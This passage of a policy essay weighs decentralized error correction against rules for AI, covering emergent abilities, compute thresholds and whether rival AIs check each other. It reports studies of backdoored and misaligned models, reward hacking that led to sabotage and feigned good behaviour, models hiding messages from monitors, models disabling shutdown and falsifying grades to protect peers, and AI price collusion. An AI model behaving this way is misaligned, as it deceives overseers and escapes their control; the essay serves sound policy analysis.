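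Outside audits produced both the first signs and the eventual alarm. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, funded the 2024 audit, and an OpenAI programme brought in Calif. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the team is a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. AI has added to its work, since the team had to go through more than 100 unusable reports in under four months while publishing 15 real flaws. The team is now changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

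### Wikipedia and the village pasture

Almost anyone can damage a Wikipedia article, or restore a damaged one with one click. In a 2004 study of the site's edit histories, Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave found that half of all mass deletions lasted less than 2.8 minutes, but the average was 7.7 days because a few survived for a very long time. In 2007 Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that editors repaired 42 percent of damage before any reader was likely to see it.

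Errors that look plausible last longer. In 2005 an anonymous user wrote on Wikipedia that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months. It harmed Seigenthaler, who had not been watching the page. Wikipedia responded by barring unregistered users from creating articles and later adopted stricter rules for biographies of living people.

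The quick repairs also depend on software. ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes likely vandalism on Wikipedia, broke down four times in early 2011. Geiger and Halfaker used these breakdowns as a natural experiment in *When the levee breaks* (2013). Without the bot, the time to undo a bad edit almost doubled, though volunteers eventually caught up. This is good evidence that many contributors can provide backup when a tool fails, and also that they rely on a central tool.

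The political economist Elinor Ostrom found similar arrangements in much older communities. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without privatizing them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him an incentive to look for violations.

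Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. They include clear boundaries, a say in the rules for those who must follow them, monitoring by people who answer to the users, and sanctions that start small and increase with repeated offences. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported.

Ostrom's work supports those who doubt that only governments can solve such problems. But the communities she studied governed themselves through rules and penalties set in advance, and some used the courts to make their agreements binding. She also limited her main cases to small-scale resources affecting 50 to 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on the resource and expected to stay.

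### Social media

*Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2021) sees no reason to expect healthy collective behaviour from billions of people on social media without deliberate stewardship. The paper contrasts social media with beehives and flocks, where natural selection shaped how animals share information and removed many arrangements that worked badly. Social media changed human communication within a few decades, and companies designed it mainly to hold attention and sell advertising.

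This is a strong answer to Kevin Kelly's praise of the hive, but the paper presents an argument and no new measurements. Having no reason to expect good results does not show that the results are bad, or that a steward would improve them. A government that steers public discussion may also use that power against its critics.

Attempts to find a simple remedy have had disappointing results. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of the companies' usual selection of posts. After three months, these users were no less polarized than those who kept the usual feed, and they had seen more content from untrustworthy sources. The experiment changed only some individuals' feeds, so the results may not hold if everyone's feed changed.

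Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, comes closer to self-correction. Users write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a note cut further reposts by almost half. It reduced reposts over the whole life of a post by only about 12 percent, because most of them came before the note appeared.

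### Are these cases typical?

Famous cases can make decentralized repair look either less or more reliable than it is. Routine repairs rarely make the news, so a list of disasters understates how often repair works. Few people outside the field, for example, will have heard of most of the 15 flaws that PHP published between the start of July and mid-October. But no list can include errors that nobody has found. XZ looks like a success because Freund discovered the backdoor, and nobody knows how many similar ones remain.

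Evidence that doesn't depend on famous cases is safer to rely on. The Wikipedia researchers worked from edit histories, and Durumeric and colleagues scanned large parts of the internet. For banking, Laeven and Valencia (2018) listed 151 systemic crises around the world between 1970 and 2017, so the 2008 crisis was exceptional more for its size than for the type of crisis it was. However, most of those countries had bank regulators, so we can't infer from the count how unregulated banks would have done.

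### What the quick corrections have in common

| Case | Time until someone or something detected it | Time from detection to repair | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious vandalism on Wikipedia | Usually minutes | Seconds | Volunteers and bots, under the site's rules |
| Flash crash (futures) | About four minutes after the steep fall began | Seconds | An exchange's automatic halt |
| XZ | Five weeks | Days | An engineer's chance discovery |
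| Heartbleed | Two years | Days for many sites, much longer for others | Outside researchers, then site operators |
| PHP | About twelve years | Two years, and still incomplete | Outside audits, then the PHP developers |
| Mortgage lending before 2008 | Years | More than a year, with a deep recession | Falling prices, then governments |

In the two fastest cases, the error was obvious, somebody had already prepared a response, and whoever acted did not need anyone's agreement. A mistaken correction would have done little harm, because an editor can restore a deleted paragraph and traders can wait five seconds. The PHP team had none of these advantages. Its members could not see how dangerous the flaw was, could not agree on a repair and could not easily undo a bad one.

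AI companies have similar advantages when a fault annoys their own customers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. People complained, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. It could do so because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. But OpenAI later said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to the flattery, and that its tests before release had missed it.

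Other faults of frontier models are more like the ones that lasted. If a model helps a customer break into someone else's network, the customer will not complain. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in its own tests, outsiders may not learn of it unless the company tells them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw every copy, just as PHP's developers cannot update every abandoned server. Unlike the herders of Törbel, who could count each other's cows, rival AI companies cannot inspect each other's models unless a contract or a law gives someone that right.

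## Do unpredicted abilities in AI models call for rules in advance?

AI developers train a large model on huge amounts of data instead of programming its abilities one by one. They then test it to find out what it can do, and the results sometimes surprise them. Supporters of mandatory testing see these surprises as the reason to test models before release. Opponents of new rules answer that officials should not write rules for abilities that nobody can foresee. Both arguments depend on how unpredictable the abilities are.

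### Sudden jumps and partial credit

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. Three-digit addition is a typical example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, recount that a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

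Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, improvement often looked smooth. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring could hide steady progress.

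The addition figures fit this explanation. If each answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently, its accuracy per digit is the cube root of its score, which gives 22, 43 and 93 percent for the three models. The second model is about twice as large as the first, and the third is 13 times as large as the second. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 points per doubling between the last two, so progress did not speed up.

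The effect is larger in longer tasks. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Average steps right | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The jump from 1 to 36 percent still matters to a regulator, even though it comes from smooth progress, because a hacker who completes only 16 of the 20 steps of a break-in has not broken in. Smooth progress does make the jump easier to predict for someone who measures accuracy on each step, but small errors in predicting that accuracy lead to large errors in predicting the success rate. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.95 per step and it turns out to be 0.93 or 0.97, the success rate will be 23 or 54 percent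 instead of 36.

All-or-nothing tests can also hide an existing danger. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, a tester who runs the task ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The way models are scored does not explain every jump in their abilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a real threshold, but a researcher who understands the mechanism can say where it lies.

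### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell all have posts at the Santa Fe Institute, and Mitchell is the computer scientist who criticized Kevin Kelly's mystical account of networks in 1995. They argue that AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely. In their view, a system shows emergence when its parts organize in a way that allows a simpler description, one that predicts what the system will do without following every part. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from the water's pressure and mass, without tracking the molecules. An ability that is merely surprising or sudden doesn't meet this standard.

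Evidence of emergence in a language model would therefore have to come from inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, which was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and appears to have formed an internal picture of the board. But another team described that picture as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model relies on it to predict moves.

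They also point out that a language model takes in an enormous amount of structure from human text, unlike a crystal, which gets its order from simple interactions among atoms. Training may in effect have programmed the model to do arithmetic. An ordinary program can also go from failing to working perfectly when somebody adds the last loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

If emergence means that a simpler description of a system has become available, it makes the system easier to predict and control. Economists, for example, can use unemployment and interest rates to anticipate a recession without tracking every household. This definition reverses the usual policy argument, because regulators should hope to find this kind of emergence in AI models. People worry instead about surprise, which can shrink as observers learn more.

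### Narrow training with broad effects

Models can also surprise researchers in ways that don't depend on how tests are scored. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

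In one variation of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The hostile answers largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. In another variation, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the model then gave hostile answers mainly to questions containing that phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

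Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. Within months, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo it. This looks like weak emergence, since nobody foresaw the behaviour but researchers could explain it afterwards.

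The effect can also arise without deliberately harmful examples. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to behave well. They had first given it documents describing ways to cheat, so the experiment was not entirely natural. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that some recent incidents were connected to faulty training environments. He added that the company runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post.

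Kaplan also published a more encouraging result from automated tests of four recent Claude models. The larger models misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to show signs of recognizing that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what looks like another sudden jump in ability. The models had to take administrative control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra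 in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, because a true success rate below 78 percent would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve was also cheap, costing $168 and taking 15.4 hours.

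Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the conditions favoured the models. The testers switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, disabled one important Windows defence. The systems also lacked recent security updates. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

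Other tests show large but partial gains between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

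AISI had seen a similar contrast in an easier simulated attack with 32 steps. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who recorded only complete break-ins would have seen a rise from zero to 30 percent, without seeing that the earlier model already completed half the steps on average.

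Testing before release also gave some warning about Astra. While still preparing the model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability, the highest in its framework for cyber risks. Tests can reveal an ability that forecasters expected later.

### How well can anyone forecast abilities?

Forecasters have had the most success predicting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. But even the trend in pretraining loss can change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

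A good forecast of loss also doesn't predict what a finished model can do. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of many tests (137 against 149). The difference in scores comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward successful answers.

Other researchers forecast test results directly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues checked six forecasting methods against past data and predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in a widely used software test by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat too high but close enough to be useful.

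Forecasts of hacking ability have mostly been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced the new estimate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the revised rate multiplies task length by 5.9, compared with 2.8 at the earlier rate.

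Forecasters could see for years that models were getting better at hacking, but not when they would be able to take over a particular kind of network. With that knowledge, a government can decide which abilities to test for, but not how many months it can safely wait.

### Testing before release or waiting to learn

The best-known argument that unpredicted abilities call for regulation is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. The paper describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear without warning and developers may not notice them even after release. It therefore proposes that developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the models, use the results to decide whether and how to release them, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Regulators would need to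 know who is building such models and have the power to enforce these standards, possibly through licences.

Adam Thierer draws the opposite conclusion and asks Congress for a "learning period" without new AI rules. On this view, if the technology is changing too fast for anyone to understand, early rules will probably target the wrong things. Opponents of early rules can add that most unexpected abilities, such as adding numbers, are harmless or useful, so a government that treats every surprise as a danger may delay many good products to catch a few bad ones.

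This is a good argument against detailed rules about what models may do. It is weaker against a duty to test, because testing is a way of learning. Without tests, society learns about a dangerous ability when someone uses it to harm people. How much burden society should accept for an earlier warning depends partly on whether the harm can be undone.

A serious test also doesn't have to delay a model's release by months. AISI ran the Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, before the model came out. Most of the work had gone into building the network, which testers can reuse. A full safety assessment, however, covers much more than one network.

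OpenAI allowed this test without a law requiring it, which opponents could also cite. But by early December AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, and said it expected to test other companies' models later. When testing is voluntary, a regulator learns least about the companies that decline it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

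A single test just before release would still miss a lot. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and few would have asked a coding model whether AI should rule over people. A model can also become more capable after release when others build tools around it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 such tools raised average success on a software test by almost 40 percent.

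Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's ability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, according to 机器之心. A duty that begins at release would not cover an internal model that escapes its test environment or helps build a more dangerous successor. The argument from surprise therefore supports testing during development and reporting incidents afterwards, as well as a check before release.

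### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

A government that requires tests must decide which developers have to run them. Several governments have based this on the amount of computing used to train a model, because developers can estimate it before they start and officials can apply the rule without understanding the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations face extra requirements. California and New York set the threshold in their laws on frontier developers at 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends such a threshold only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and advises regulators to update it and combine it with other measures.

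The compute filter has begun to miss important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

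In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. The threshold may therefore catch the strongest models while missing others that are nearly as capable.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far behind the frontier by then. The threshold can therefore burden developers of ordinary models while missing a more efficient, more dangerous model.

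This supports the opponents' warning about rules that rest on a forecast. Caputo (2025) had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming larger training runs would remain the main route to better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier AI safety bill partly because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The next year he signed a narrower law that still used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

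Replacing computing power with another single number would not solve the problem. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers do not pay for it. Or they could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

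Tests of what a model can do give regulators the closest measure of what they want to know, but developers can run them only after training the model. If every developer had to run them, small companies would bear costs that a computing-power threshold now spares them. A sensible arrangement would require basic tests only for models above such a threshold, then use the results to decide which developers must do more. Regulators would also need the power to include a model below the threshold, as the European Commission already has.

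Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ operations, though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The lower threshold would help only for a while. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so lawmakers who set a threshold should also decide who may change it and how quickly.

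## Will many competing AI systems keep one another in check?

Tests and thresholds need a government to set and enforce them. Some writers would leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems, which could be as fast and capable as the systems they monitor.

David Brin, a science-fiction writer, has argued at length that competing AIs could keep one another in check. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he wants powerful AIs to "hold each other accountable" without a central agency ruling them all. In Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, he argues that a great variety of minds far more powerful than ours could control each other. Brin (2026), in *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, adds that competition between lawyers, businesses or scientists is "the only method that ever tamed human predators".

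Brin doesn't expect competing AI systems to keep one another in check automatically. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) sets three conditions. The top AIs must be separate individuals, because they cannot be rivals if one corporation controls them all. They must be rewarded, for example with memory or processing power, for exposing each other's faults. Those that grow large must split into smaller ones to keep the competition fair. When a reader commented that competitive games need "rules and referees", Brin agreed.

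The economist Robin Hanson relies more on existing institutions. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he expects "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply AIs and test them carefully because they are liable for any damage the AIs cause. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) adds that the best AIs in each area will have many similarly able competitors, and that firms rarely cheat customers in ways the customers can't see. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that it matters more whether robots obey the law than whether they share our values. The e/acc writers, who want society to keep as much variety as possible, also prefer many AIs to one.

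Having many AI suppliers can be better than a monopoly even if no AI ever exposes another, because customers can leave a bad supplier and no single company decides what everyone gets. The claim that rivals will find and punish misconduct is harder to defend because it also requires that AIs fail in different ways, can see each other's misconduct, benefit from exposing it, and do not gain more by colluding.

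### Five checkers and one blind spot

Suppose that five AIs check the same work and each misses 10 percent of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. All five then miss the same 5 percent of faults, so about 1 fault in 20 gets through. That is 5,000 times as many as before, although each checker is as good as it was. A sixth checker with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

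Current models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

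Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would attract people too. But the shared errors had practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. They then simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected from 20 independent rankings. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so only part of the gap is due to error.

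*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent if their errors correlate at 0.77, compared with 53 percent if they correlate at 0.2.

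Newer models may differ more from each other than these do. But if better models tend to share more errors, as Kim and colleagues found, improvement alone is unlikely to make their mistakes independent.

### Will one AI report another?

AI systems can keep one another in check only if they can tell which of them did what. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several copies running on more than one model. Brin wants each AI to have a core identity that others can check, like a driver's licence. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity owned by people and run by AIs, which could hold property and go to court. Both proposals need a registry or a court that the AIs do not control.

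AIs can also hide what they are doing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model had to pass a secret message to another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26 percent of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18 percent, although neither had special training for the task.

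An AI that does notice misconduct may not report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that could lead to another model being shut down. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with the other one but never asked it to protect that model. All eight did so in some way, for example by introducing errors into their answers, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other model's internal settings to another server. They protected even uncooperative models, though less often than cooperative ones. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models assigned to grade another model seemed to grade it accurately when there were signs that humans were watching, but falsified the scores when there were none.

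The highest rate of protection across many artificial situations was 99 percent, and the average was lower. Brin could also reply that these models had nothing to gain from exposing a peer, so his proposal remains untested. But the results count against assuming that AIs will treat each other as rivals by default.

### Sellers that stop competing

Economists have studied collusion between algorithms mostly in markets. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returning to high prices. Critics doubted that the result mattered in practice, because the programs needed very long training and competitors could easily exploit them.

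Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profit from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

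Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. They rose more when the instructions simply repeated that profit was the goal than when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' notes often warned against price wars. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning of this kind, the agent set higher prices. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

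This would be hard for a seller to notice. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that real sellers differ from one another more than the agents in such experiments do. Using the open model DeepSeek-R1, they varied the agents one feature at a time. They instructed a "patient" agent to maximize profit over a long period.

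| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, as did having four or five sellers instead of two. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Brin's third condition, that competing AIs should be similar in size, may therefore do little to prevent collusion.

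How a company uses a model also affects whether competition keeps prices down. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up close to the competitive price. Language models that saw the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that received only a summary and revised their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they competed against others of the same kind. An inspector who examined only the model would miss this difference.

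Some evidence comes from real markets, though it involves older software than language models. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose by 28 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

### The price of silence

Setting high prices together is not the same as covering up for each other, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose that two AIs each gain v per month as long as neither reports the other, and that after one report the arrangement ends for good. If a gain next month is worth δ times as much as a gain now, staying silent is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, so reporting pays only if the reward R satisfies

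R > v / (1 − δ)

With v = 1, the reward must exceed 10 if δ = 0.9 and 100 if δ = 0.99. Brin's rewards would therefore have to be large if the AIs are patient and expect to deal with each other for a long time. More witnesses help, since only one has to speak up. This fits the weak collusion among five sellers in Keppo's experiment, though the jump to 36 percent with three sellers suggests that adding one competitor may not be enough.

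Openness between rivals can also help them collude. Brin wants AIs to examine each other's operations, but an AI that can see what its rivals do can punish one that stops colluding. In Keppo's experiment, giving one seller less data reduced the price increase from 22 to 7 percent. It may be safer for companies to show detailed records to an outside auditor than to each other.

### Would powerful AIs respect human rights?

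Brin and Hanson also expect competition to protect people from AIs much more capable than they are. Guive suggests in *The case for AI property rights* that it might, because if a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would fear that it might be next. Similarly, the other American states could easily seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, but then nobody's property would be safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier debated Hanson, and Nate Soares doubt that such an arrangement would include humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, suggests that several AIs might merge or build a joint successor that serves all their goals. According to *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, Hanson considers it "quite implausible" that all advanced AIs would naturally merge to defeat the checks of competition.

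Guive's argument would fail if AIs could reliably tell their own property from ours, even if they never merged. In the late nineteenth century, rival European powers divided most of Africa among themselves, and doing so did not make them fear for their own land.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that mutual enforcement works only while a majority, weighted by power, remains committed to the law. That commitment may survive among AIs if people hold it for reasons that apply to any intelligent agent, but it may not if they hold it out of empathy or conformity. Experiments with two sellers in a simulated market cannot settle which is the case.

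### Markets that somebody designs

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure among interacting AIs: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. They list seven factors that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, security weaknesses, and "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has.

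Some of these failures can happen without bad intentions or collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each working as intended, reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed for about $24 million. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing AIs together as well as separately, developing secure ways for agents to interact, and settling who is liable when no single system caused the harm. They also warn that several methods for making AI safe, such as having one model oversee another, could fail if the models collude.

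In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence first arises from a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, which they call the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Testing each agent would then not establish that the group is safe. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in virtual markets partly or completely closed off from the outside world, which would need sound trading rules, auditable records, reputation tracking and oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats an unplanned market with open boundaries as the default, and suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may have to go through a closed market first.

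These proposals use competition, but they also need someone to build the walls and keep the records. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI’s*, the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. But the framers did not rely on rivalry alone either; they wrote those checks down in advance.

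### One overseer or many?

Opponents of central oversight reply that the overseer also needs oversight. The economist John Cochrane, in an essay excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, wants competition and the rule of law instead of "the tyranny of the regulator". A single agency may be wrong, serve the companies it supervises, or use its power against political opponents. Its mistakes also affect everyone at once, as when one banking rule led many banks to buy the same mortgage securities before 2008.

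This is a good argument against replacing all other checks with one agency, but not against adding an agency to them. In the example of the five checkers, a sixth that misses 30 percent of faults would be three times as error-prone as each of the others. But if its misses are independent of theirs, it still reduces the share of faults that get through from 5 to 1.5 percent. An outside examiner can therefore be useful without being cleverer than the AIs, as long as it does not rely on the same models. It doesn't have to be a government agency, but it needs access and a source of income that the companies can't cut off.

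Which arrangement works better depends on the risk. If the main danger is that one company or government controls the most powerful AI, having several independent developers helps directly, even if their models all have the same blind spots. Competition also works well against faults that customers notice and that a rival's product doesn't have. For faults that most models share, the evidence favours examiners who use different methods. For collusion, it favours an outside authority that can examine how sellers use their models, along with enough sellers with different goals and data. When agents react to each other faster than people can follow, a common rule, such as the automatic halt that interrupted the flash crash, works better than waiting for a competitor to step in.

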